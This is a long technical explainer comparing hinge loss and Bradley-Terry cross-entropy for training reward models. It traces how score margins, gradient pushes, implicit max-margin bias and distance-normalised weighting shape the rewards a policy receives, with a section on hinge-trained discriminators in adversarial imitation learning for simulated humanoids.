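# Hinge loss versus cross-entropy for training reward models, and how score margins change the reward signal

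## How a classifier's scores become rewards

A reward model is a learned model that assigns a number to an output, such as a chatbot's answer. A second model then trains with that number as its reward. People use reward models because they can often recognise a good answer without being able to write a formula for one, while reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, requires a formula or a substitute. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model that can follow questions, collecting human preferences to fit a reward model, and optimising the language model against the reward model's ratings. The model being trained in the last step is usually called the policy.

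Fitting a reward model is mostly a classification problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training a binary classifier to tell preferred responses from dispreferred ones. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, which measures how far a score is from where it should be. Cross-entropy and hinge loss are two standard choices. Hinge loss falls to zero once a score has cleared the boundary between the two labels by a set distance. Cross-entropy keeps falling past the boundary, ever more slowly, and never reaches zero. Classifiers trained with either loss can sort the same answers correctly but give them different scores, and the policy trains on those scores.

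To build a reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the model's last internal state into a single number. That number, before any rescaling or clipping, is the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for reasoning quality this way in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 103,000 comparisons. The much smaller reward model in *OR Else* (2026) keeps a 1-billion-parameter Llama frozen and trains only a scoring head of about a million parameters, on 8,000 comparisons.

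### Labels on single items and labels on pairs

In the simplest set-up, each output is labelled good or bad. Lambert gives the example of outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution to a problem will end in the right answer. An automatic checker can supply the labels, and training doesn't require a second solution to the same problem for comparison. In imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator trains alongside the policy to tell the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and its score serves as the reward. For single items, the predicted label flips at a score of zero, which is the decision boundary.

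Open-ended writing rarely has a checker, so developers collect comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged most pairs, marking one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and 7,118 pairs were usable. Comparisons are often easier to make reliably than ratings on an absolute scale, but they are still opinions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

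With pairs, the relevant quantity is the score gap Δ, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The decision boundary is now at Δ = 0, whatever the two individual scores are. The type of reward model depends on the form of the labels, not their subject. Lambert points out that pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and training on the gap produces an ordinary preference-style reward model, not an outcome reward model.

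### Four losses on one pair of responses

Here s is a score, y is a label of +1 or −1, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

Single-item cross-entropy treats σ(s) as the probability that the item is good. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, −log σ(y·s).

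The pairwise version comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ above zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is e raised to the item's score, dividing the numerator and denominator by pᵢ turns this probability into σ(Δ), the sigmoid of the score gap. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(Δ). It is cross-entropy with the score gap in place of a single score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

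Hinge loss comes from support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, and doesn't use probabilities. It reaches zero at a set distance past the decision boundary, called the margin m. For a single item, the loss is max(0, m − y·s). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes this form for reward models that train on individually labelled segments of text. For a pair, the loss is max(0, m − Δ). *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares this form with the Bradley-Terry loss and single-item cross-entropy on the same preference data.

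Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.2, a gap of 0.7. For the single-item losses, the preferred response has the label +1 (good) and the rejected one has −1 (bad). Both hinge margins are 1.

| Loss | Formula | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item cross-entropy | −log σ(y·s), summed over both responses | 0.474 + 0.598 = 1.072 |
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 0.403 |
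| Single-item hinge | max(0, m − y·s), summed over both responses | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Pairwise hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 0.3 |

Both scores have the right sign and the preferred response scores higher, but all four losses are above zero, so all four would keep moving the scores. The sizes of the losses are not comparable with one another, because the slope of a loss determines how it moves a score. When the gap reaches 1, the pairwise hinge loss falls to zero and stops moving the scores for this pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.313 at that gap and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so it would keep moving them.

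Now add 3 to both scores, making them 3.5 and 2.8. The gap is still 0.7, so neither pairwise loss changes. The single-item losses rise to 2.89 for cross-entropy and 3.8 for hinge, because the rejected response now scores far above zero, on the "good" side. Models that learn only from pairs therefore have no meaningful zero. Two responses with equal scores always produce a Bradley-Terry loss of log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* notes, whether both scores are −5 or both are 50. A positive score from a single-item model classifies that item as good, whereas a positive score from a pairwise model means little without another score to compare it with.

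Bradley-Terry remains the default in 2026 for reward models that output a score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes that the pairwise formulation "dominates current practice", and Zhang and colleagues chose it as standard procedure. The edition of Lambert's book dated 29 November 2026 adds that many well-known projects have modified the loss, but no modification has become the accepted best practice. Hinge loss appears mostly as a variant that researchers compare with Bradley-Terry. *RRC* (2026) also identifies a second mainstream type of reward model, a generative language model that writes out its judgement in words.

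### What people mean by "margin"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "margin", which in a hinge loss means the threshold m. Practitioners choose m before training, on practical grounds. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and settled on 2. For the pair above, with its gap of 0.7, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of zero because the gap already exceeds it, while a margin of 2 gives a loss of 1.3 because the gap falls short by that amount.

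"Margin" can also refer to a number m subtracted inside the sigmoid of a Bradley-Terry loss, giving −log σ(Δ − m). This shifts the cross-entropy curve sideways without changing its shape. Meta used this additive margin for its Llama 2 models, with a larger m when annotators had a stronger preference. Afsharrad and colleagues list one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and finally 0 for "negligibly better". With m at 3, the loss on the example pair rises from 0.40 to 2.40. Wang and colleagues interpret the subtraction as an assumption that the gap should be at least m. When the gap reaches m, a hinge loss with that margin would be zero, but this loss is log 2, the same as for a tie under plain Bradley-Terry, and it keeps falling as the gap grows.

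"Reward margin" can also mean the measured difference between a trained model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, rather than a setting. Lambert uses it this way when suggesting that readers train a small reward model and watch whether the margin grows. "Score gap" is a clearer name for this measurement. A model trained with a hinge margin of 1 may well show gaps of 3 on easy pairs and 0.1 on hard ones, or score the wrong response higher.

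Some researchers also use "margin" for a weight that multiplies the whole loss. Wang and colleagues introduced one version as "Scaled Bradley-Terry", −m·log σ(Δ), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. They compare it to showing the model the clear-cut pairs more often. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same construction with weights of 1, 3 and 10, under the heading "Bradley-Terry loss with margin". A weight of 10 turns the example pair's loss of 0.403 into 4.03. The weight makes the pair count for more in training but sets no target for the gap between its scores, so a result about a "margin loss" is hard to interpret without the formula.

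### From the score to the policy

Once the reward model is trained, policy training uses only its scores, not the loss. This creates a slight mismatch, because a preference model learns from pairs of outputs but gives the policy a separate score for each one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes this as an advantage, since developers can swap one ranking loss for another and use the resulting reward model in the same way. However, changing the loss may also change the rewards.

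Policy training runs in a loop. The policy generates outputs for a prompt and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, which in simple versions is the average reward for that prompt, and what is left over is the output's advantage. Finally the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

advantage × ∇ log π(output | prompt),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the output and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes that output more likely. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. Only the reward's value enters the update, so the algorithm never has to differentiate through the reward model.

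Subtracting a baseline reduces noise. The textbook's raw rewards of 2 for good outputs and −50 for bad ones would make updates erratic, and centring them helps. Pairwise scores also have an arbitrary zero point, which stops mattering when the baseline is an average over the same prompt, because adding 3 to every score then leaves the advantages unchanged. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the differences between scores, though some algorithms rescale those as well.

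Another term keeps the policy close to the starting model. A frozen copy of that model computes the probability of the same text, and the algorithm penalizes the policy for moving away from those probabilities. This term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still give the policy different rewards. For example, one model might score a good, a middling and a poor answer to the same prompt 2, 1.9 and 0, while another scores them 2, 0.1 and 0. A test that checks only which response in each pair scores higher would give both models the same result. But subtracting the average score, 1.3 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, gives the middling answer an advantage of +0.6 under the first and −0.6 under the second. The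 policy therefore learns to produce that answer more often with the first model and less often with the second. Does the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy change these rewards in a way that makes the policy better or worse?

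## How each loss moves the scores during training

A loss changes a reward model's scores only through its slope. After each batch of comparisons, gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a pairwise loss L, the chain rule splits the move for one pair into three factors:

change in parameters = learning rate × (−dL/dΔ) × ∇Δ

Here ∇Δ is the direction in parameter space that widens the score gap fastest. It depends on the network and the two responses, but not on the loss. Hinge loss and cross-entropy therefore differ only in −dL/dΔ, a single number per pair that sets how strongly training widens the gap.

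### The push at each score gap

The Bradley-Terry loss −log σ(Δ) equals log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Its derivative with respect to Δ is −e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ)), or −σ(−Δ), so the push is σ(−Δ), the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference. If the model gives the right preference a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1.

For pairwise hinge loss, the push is 1 below m and 0 above it. With an additive margin, it is σ(m − Δ).

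| Score gap Δ | Bradley-Terry, σ(−Δ) | Hinge, m = 1 | Additive margin, σ(m − Δ), m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 1 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.047 |

The same formulas work for single items if y·s replaces Δ. *Foundations of Large Language Models* uses a hinge margin of 1, so a text segment labelled unethical stops contributing to training once its score falls to −1.

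Cross-entropy, like hinge loss, keeps widening the score gap after the preferred response already scores higher. At a gap of 0.5, for example, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss is still more than a third of its maximum. Hinge loss pushes harder while the gap is between zero and the margin m, but it stops once the gap exceeds m, while cross-entropy continues to push.

The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients when the model ranks a pair badly wrong. For those pairs, the size of the gradient with respect to the score margin approaches its maximum of 1. It is 0.5 for a tie, so Roitman is also wrong that the gradients are largest when the two responses have similar scores.

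An appendix to *APLOT* (2025), a method that adapts the additive margin to each pair, derives the push σ(m − Δ) and concludes that the model mainly updates when the gap is at or below the margin. But the push shrinks only gradually as the gap grows, and is 0.5 when the gap equals the margin. With m = 3, a pair with a gap of 3 gets about ten times the push that plain Bradley-Terry would give it, and a pair with a gap of 4 still gets a push of 0.27.

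### One pair through time

Over many updates, the two losses move the scores along very different paths. The example here is a reward model whose last layer computes a score as w·h + b, where h is the network's internal representation of the response and w is a list of weights. Only w and b are trained. Because b cancels out, the gap between the two scores is w·(h₊ − h₋), where h₊ represents the preferred response and h₋ the rejected one.

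For a single pair, with very small training steps, the gap grows at a rate of c times the push. The constant c is the learning rate multiplied by the squared distance between h₊ and h₋. Under Bradley-Terry this gives

dΔ/dt = c·σ(−Δ).

Rearranging gives (1 + e^Δ) dΔ = c dt, and integrating from a starting gap of zero gives

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + ct.

Once the gap exceeds about 3, the exponential dominates the left side and Δ is roughly log(ct). The gap has no upper limit, but raising it by one more unit takes about 2.7 times as much total training. Under hinge loss the equation is dΔ/dt = c, so the gap grows linearly until it reaches m at ct = m, then stops.

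The table shows the training time, in units of 1/c, that a pair needs to reach a given gap from a tie.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Hinge, m = 1 | Additive margin, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 22 | never | 4.0 |
| 6 | 408 | never | 26 |
| 10 | 22,035 | never | 1,107 |

With an additive margin m, the score gap eventually follows m + log(ct). The gap is then about m larger than it would be without the margin, but it grows just as slowly.

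Training steps have a finite size, so a hinge-trained gap can overshoot m. More importantly, all pairs share the same weights. A pair that has reached m contributes no gradient, but updates from other pairs can still change its gap. With m = 1, for example, they can raise the gap to 3 or lower it back below 1. The hinge margin therefore sets where a pair's own gradient becomes zero, but it doesn't limit how large the gap can get.

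### Separable data and the maximum-margin direction

With many pairs, some weight vectors may rank every training pair correctly. Such data are called linearly separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which of these vectors gradient descent finds when it minimises the logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy. They proved that after t steps the weights behave as

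w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a y·s of at least 1. So the weights grow without bound, while their direction approaches the one a support vector machine would choose.

The theorem also applies to Bradley-Terry training when the network is frozen, because the loss is then logistic regression on the differences h₊ − h₋. Soudry and colleagues assume a classifier with no constant term, and this holds here because b cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other.

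Cross-entropy ends up maximising a margin even though its formula doesn't contain one. When the gap Δ is large, the push on a pair, σ(−Δ), is close to e^(−Δ), so pairs with smaller gaps dominate the update. A pair with a gap of 5 gets about 150 times the push of a pair with a gap of 10. If the weights double in length, the gaps become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gaps affect the direction of the weights, and these pairs define the maximum-margin solution.

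Sutherland (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization and Margins* that ŵ is also the shortest weight vector that brings the hinge loss with a margin of 1 down to zero. Gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore heads towards this hinge solution. Gradient descent on plain hinge loss may not reach it, because it stops at the first weight vector that clears the margin on every pair, which needn't be the shortest. Finding the shortest takes an added penalty on the size of the weights.

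The convergence is very slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Increasing the length of the weights magnifies every score, including the scores of images the model still gets wrong, and cross-entropy gives a larger loss for confident mistakes.

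The scale of a reward model's scores therefore partly reflects how long training lasted, and held-out loss is a poor guide to when ranking accuracy has stopped improving.

This may not fully apply to language-model reward models, because training usually updates the whole network, often with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam did not reach it even after two million epochs. Sutherland describes later proofs that, for some deep networks, gradient descent with small steps roughly increases the margin relative to the size of the weights, though it does not always reach even a local maximum of that margin.

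Preference data also contain contradictory labels. If no weight vector can rank every pair as labelled, a linear layer trained with cross-entropy settles on finite scores that depend on how often annotators agree. A large network trained for long enough may still memorise the contradictions. Noise, short training and weight penalties all restrain the scores' tendency to grow without bound.

### Why a hinge margin means little by itself

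If the hinge margin doubles from 1 to 2 and every score doubles with it, the ranking is unchanged and each pair's hinge loss exactly doubles, since max(0, 2m − 2Δ) = 2·max(0, m − Δ), where m is the original margin and Δ is the original score difference. When nothing else limits the scores, a linear model can meet the larger margin by scaling up its weights, so the margin's size matters only when something else does limit them. Sutherland therefore fixes the margin at 1 without losing any solutions.

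One such limit is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Let the objective for a linear scoring layer be the total hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², and write w as m times another vector v. The objective becomes

m × [Σ max(0, 1 − v·x) + λm‖v‖²],

where x is h₊ − h₋ for each pair. The factor in front doesn't affect which v is best. So a margin of m with a penalty of λ gives the same ranking as a margin of 1 with a penalty of λm. Doubling the margin is the same as doubling the weight decay. A paper that reports its best margin but not its weight decay has left out half of the setting.

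The learning rate and the length of training also affect whether pairs reach the margin. In the one-pair example, a hinge-trained gap needs training time m/c to reach the margin, so a margin of 4 takes four times as long as a margin of 1. If training ends before any pair reaches the margin, the loss acts as a straight line, and every pair gets the same push of 1 throughout, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. The initial scores matter too, because gaps that start around 5 already exceed a margin of 0.5.

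With the Bradley-Terry loss, with or without an additive margin, the sigmoid fixes the unit of a score gap as log-odds. Doubling a gap from 0.7 to 1.4 raises the predicted probability of the preference from 67% to 80%. An additive margin of 3 is therefore a shift of 3 in log-odds, whatever the weight decay.

There may also be a limit on how quickly the score can change as the representation changes. If the score can rise by at most K per unit of distance (a Lipschitz limit), two responses whose representations are 0.01 apart can differ in score by at most 0.01K. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use pairs of this kind to prove a negative theorem. They assume that for some pairs every available model gives nearly equal scores, although at least one ranks the pair correctly. If the scores for a pair can differ by at most 0.01, a model that scores everything equally has a Bradley-Terry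 loss of 0.693, and the best achievable loss is 0.688. The losses differ by only 0.005, but the best model ranks the pair correctly and the model with equal scores does not, because the paper counts a tie as an error. Getting the loss close to its minimum therefore guarantees nothing about ranking errors.

Mohri and Zhong conclude that a guarantee requires enforcing a minimum gap. Their theorem doesn't favour ordinary hinge loss over cross-entropy, because hinge loss with m = 1 fails in the same way: its value on the same pair is 1 for equal scores and 0.99 at best. The proof also relies on a worst case in which all the data is concentrated on one nearly indistinguishable pair. Mohri and Zhong favour the cubic hinge, a relative of hinge loss, over logistic loss when a model has limited capacity to satisfy margins. They also warn that a large fixed margin on two near-synonymous responses forces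 the model to learn a spurious difference between them.

### Solved pairs, unsolved pairs and wrong labels

A margin of any size changes which pairs drive training, as long as pairs can reach it. For example, a batch of 256 pairs late in a run might contain 240 that the model has separated by a gap of 3, 12 correctly labeled pairs that are still tied, and 4 mislabeled pairs with a gap of −2 relative to their labels.

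| Group | Bradley-Terry push | Hinge push, m = 1 | Additive-margin push, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 solved pairs | 11.4 | 0 | 120 |
| 12 tied pairs | 6.0 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 4 pairs with wrong labels | 3.5 | 4 | 4.0 |

These totals ignore the different directions in which pairs move the parameters, but they show how much of the push comes from each group of pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the solved pairs contribute over half of the push just because there are so many of them, while under hinge loss they contribute nothing. Roitman, describing the same loss in search ranking, presents this as an advantage because the model doesn't waste capacity on pairs it has already separated. With an additive margin of 3, however, nearly 90% of the push comes from pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

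In the flat region, hinge loss treats a pair with a gap of 1.1 the same as one with a gap of 5, so any information in these pairs about how much better one response is stops affecting training. If updates from other pairs start to shrink a gap of 3, the Bradley-Terry gradient opposes the change and grows slightly at every step, whereas hinge loss has no effect until the gap falls below m.

Wrong labels make this worse. A mislabeled pair gets close to the full gradient under every loss in the table, because the model's scores strongly contradict the label. Under hinge loss, the solved pairs no longer contribute any gradient, so the mislabeled pairs make up a larger share of the total. The 4 mislabeled pairs in this batch supply 25% of the total gradient magnitude under hinge loss and 17% under Bradley-Terry. If the tied pairs also reach the margin, the mislabeled pairs supply all of it under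 hinge loss.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model with hinge loss in their work on ordinal feedback. To explain their results, they suggest that noisy overlap between the representations of preferred and rejected responses may keep hinge loss from establishing a good boundary. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

### The distance between the two responses

The push is only one factor in the update. The other, ∇Δ, can differ enormously between pairs even when the model is equally wrong about them. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined this factor for Bradley-Terry reward models. In the final scoring layer, the size of one pair's update is exactly

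σ(−Δ) × ‖h₊ − h₋‖,

the push multiplied by the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper limit proportional to the same product, assuming that the network changes smoothly.

When one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, the two texts have little in common, so their representations are far apart and the update is large. Xie and colleagues give a contrasting example with two versions of a Go function that should return a number's largest prime factor. The correct version checks whether each divisor j is prime, and the wrong one checks n instead. Only one version works, but because they differ by a single letter, their representations are nearly identical and the update is tiny.

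Their measurements support the derivation. Among pairs with almost the same score gap, and so almost the same push, the size of the gradient rose steadily with the distance. In RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients of any category.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

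μ / (‖h₊ − h₋‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance across recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and one at twice the average counts half. In the scoring layer the distance cancels, so the size of the update depends on the push alone. The gap itself still moves more slowly for close pairs, because the same change in the weights makes less difference to two similar representations.

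Xie and colleagues trained two base models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each and tuned the learning rate of the Bradley-Terry baseline by grid search. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Base model and data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
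| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

The gains are mostly in reasoning, as the derivation predicts, and down-weighting distant pairs reduces accuracy in some other categories. With Llama on the Skywork data, accuracy fell from 86.03% to 83.80% on chat and from 89.86% to 88.78% on safety. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The average gain was 1.46 ± 0.61 points and the gain in reasoning was 5.16 ± 2.13 points, so the effect looks real, but its size is uncertain.

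On Unified-Feedback, the NormBT paper also compares its method with three changes to the push. An additive margin equal to the difference in the responses' ratings did worse than plain Bradley-Terry with both base models, averaging 71.23% with Gemma and 74.15% with Llama. Multiplying the loss by that difference did slightly better with Gemma (72.53%) and slightly worse with Llama (74.84%). Label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain, did worse with both, at 69.95% and 74.39%. It subtracts 0.1 from the push, so the push reaches zero at a gap of about 2.2 and turns negative beyond it, which gives cross-entropy a stopping point much like a hinge's. Adding NormBT to the three variants raised their Gemma averages to 72.30%, 73.36% and 73.46%, respectively.

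Other ways of controlling the updates did little to improve Gemma's average score. Normalising the representations before the scoring layer gave 72.25%, clipping large gradients gave 72.69%, and a penalty that keeps the scores in each batch centred on zero gave 72.23%. The details of NormBT matter a good deal. Without the running average it scored 67.78%, well below plain Bradley-Terry, because distances drift during training and the raw weights drift with them. NormBT scored 71.88% when it measured distance by cosine similarity, and 69.68% when it used representations averaged over the whole response.

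NormBT's gains on harder benchmarks were uneven. It raised the average from 30.08% to 34.17% on RewardBench 2, from 57.87% to 58.98% on RM-Bench, and from 50.82% to 51.33% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Xie and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 402 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, used as the judge, scored NormBT's choices higher than those of every baseline. The judge was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, which also supplied the smaller models' training pairs, so it is not an independent measure of quality. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

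Hinge loss has the same distance factor, since ∇Δ doesn't depend on the loss. Its cutoff might partly compensate, because distant pairs would reach the margin quickly and drop out, while close pairs would keep their full weight. Xie and colleagues compared only variants of Bradley-Terry, so their experiments can't show whether this happens. Both remedies would also amplify the same kind of noise, because close pairs include near-duplicates between which the annotator chose almost at random, as well as pairs where one response contains a subtle error. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings before training and advise care with noisier data.

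## The case for hinge loss: a bounded score used directly as the reward

The best argument for hinge loss comes from imitation learning, where the reward model and the policy train at the same time. A reward model that becomes very confident during this training can leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. This is less of a concern with a fixed set of preference pairs, where the reward model can become very confident about the easy pairs and still rank the rest correctly.

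Most of this work builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL adapts generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator. For example, the policy might control a simulated human body, with motion-capture recordings of a person walking as the expert data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on the expert's movements, labelled +1, and the policy's, labelled −1, and updating the policy with the discriminator's output as its reward.

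GAIL trains the discriminator with single-item cross-entropy. If the expert makes a certain movement with frequency p_E and the policy makes it with frequency p_π, the average loss on that movement is

−p_E log σ(s) − p_π log σ(−s),

which is lowest at s = log(p_E/p_π). The ideal score is therefore the logarithm of how many times more often the expert makes the movement than the policy does. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which uses a language model to propose new reward functions, treats the reward as some function of this score. Common choices start from D = σ(s), the probability that the movement came from the expert.

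### How the reward vanishes

At the start of training, the simulated character flails and falls over, and the discriminator soon learns to tell all of its attempts from the expert's motion. D is then close to zero for every attempt. The review *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls this discriminator saturation.

The problem also occurs later in training. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes a test on a humanoid learning to walk from 74 motion clips. When the policy was paused after substantial training, a retrained discriminator very quickly learned to separate the policy's movements from the expert's almost perfectly. The paper leaves open why adversarial imitation still works about as well as its alternatives. One suggestion is that a constantly changing policy keeps the discriminator from separating the two so well.

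Suppose the character drops straight to the floor in one attempt and takes one step before falling in another. The discriminator gives these attempts scores of −8 and −6, which would mean that the policy makes these movements about 3,000 and 400 times as often as the expert does.

| Reward | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
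| log D | −8.000 | −6.002 | 1.998 |
| Raw logit, s | −8 | −6 | 2 |

The second attempt is better, but the first two rewards are barely higher for it. A small penalty for wasted energy, or noise in the estimated baseline, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.002. The raw logit (the score before the sigmoid) differs by 2. All four rows use the same discriminator, so the difference in reward nearly disappears because of the function applied to the score, not because of cross-entropy training alone.

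Many papers call the problem "vanishing gradients", a term from image GANs, where the generator's update passes through the discriminator. In imitation learning, the policy's update usually doesn't pass through the discriminator. *ADP* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, states that the discriminator affects the policy only through the reward. The difference in reward between attempts is what vanishes. Some policy-training algorithms rescale advantages, which can magnify a tiny difference again unless another reward or noise outweighs it.

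The raw logit also has drawbacks as a reward. It is unbounded, and cross-entropy keeps increasing its magnitude as long as the two sources remain separable. *PDM* (2026), which trains legged robots with the logit as a reward, warns that it can fall sharply. Hinge loss is attractive because it keeps the score on a modest scale without a sigmoid, which would flatten it.

### Maximum margins before GAIL

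Researchers used margins to learn rewards well before GAIL. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. Their reward was a weighted sum of features. In each round, the algorithm chose the weights that maximized the margin between the expert's total reward and the highest total among the policies found so far, then trained a new policy on that reward. It capped the length of the weight vector at 1, since otherwise it could double the margin just by doubling the weights.

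In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Drew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich made the required margin depend on the alternative. The more a path differed from the expert's, the larger the margin by which the expert's path had to beat it. In 2017 Jae Hyun Lim and Jong Chul Ye brought hinge loss to GANs by training a discriminator with the loss used in support vector machines. Several well-known image generators then adopted it.

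### Xu and Karamouzas's simulated humanoid

Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, used Lim and Ye's hinge loss to train a simulated humanoid. They wanted to avoid a discriminator so good that it gives every attempt a very low reward, or so weak that it gives high rewards to sloppy imitations and the policy stops improving.

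Xu and Karamouzas's discriminator takes as input the positions and orientations of body parts over five consecutive frames. It is trained with the single-item hinge loss and a margin of 1, so policy movements stop contributing to the loss once their score falls to −1, and expert movements once theirs reaches +1. Xu and Karamouzas argue that this prevents over-optimisation and yields a score that rises with similarity to the expert, and that they can use this score as the reward without converting it to a probability.

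The loss doesn't actually confine scores to the range from −1 to 1, so they also clip them. The reward is

r = (1/32) × Σ clip(sᵢ, −1, 1),

averaged over 32 discriminators. These share all their layers except the last, which starts from different random weights in each. The averaging can restore some of the detail that clipping removes. If all 32 score the first weak attempt below −1, its reward is −1. If 8 of them give the second attempt −0.6 and the rest still score it below −1, its reward is −0.9.

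The loss also includes a gradient penalty, which depends on how fast the score changes as the movement changes. For each pair of movements, one from the expert and one from the policy, the penalty is 10(‖∇s‖ − 1)², where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the discriminator's input, evaluated at a random blend of the two movements. The penalty discourages the score from jumping between +1 and −1 over a tiny change in pose.

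Each policy trained on 20 million simulation steps, which took about 12 hours on one machine. Xu and Karamouzas measured imitation error as the average distance between the character's body parts and the corresponding parts in the recording. Across 20 single motions, mean error ranged from 4 centimetres for a sashaying walk to 30 centimetres for a sharp turn while running.

| Motion | Imitation error (metres) |
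|---|---|
| Walk | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Punch | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Run | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Spinning jump | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
| Long jump | 0.21 ± 0.07 |
| Roll | 0.26 ± 0.06 |

A single policy could also learn several related clips. One that learned five ways of getting up from the floor had an error of 0.18 metres. Another that learned four very different jumps had a larger error of 0.37 metres.

The bounded score was also useful after training. When a user asks the character to switch from jumping to running, the system checks the score that the running policy's discriminators give the current pose. Xu and Karamouzas ran 10,000 trials and found that a threshold of 0.1 gave a success rate above 95%. A preference model's score couldn't work this way, because its zero point is arbitrary. But a model trained with cross-entropy on single items could, so this advantage comes more from labeling single items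 than from the hinge loss.

### What the ablations leave out

Xu and Karamouzas compared their method with an earlier version of GAIL for motion capture. On the spinning jump and the long jump, their method performed about as well as a tracking method with a carefully hand-designed reward, while the GAIL baseline didn't learn effectively within 20 million steps. But their method differed from the baseline in its loss, number of discriminators and gradient penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hinge loss contributed.

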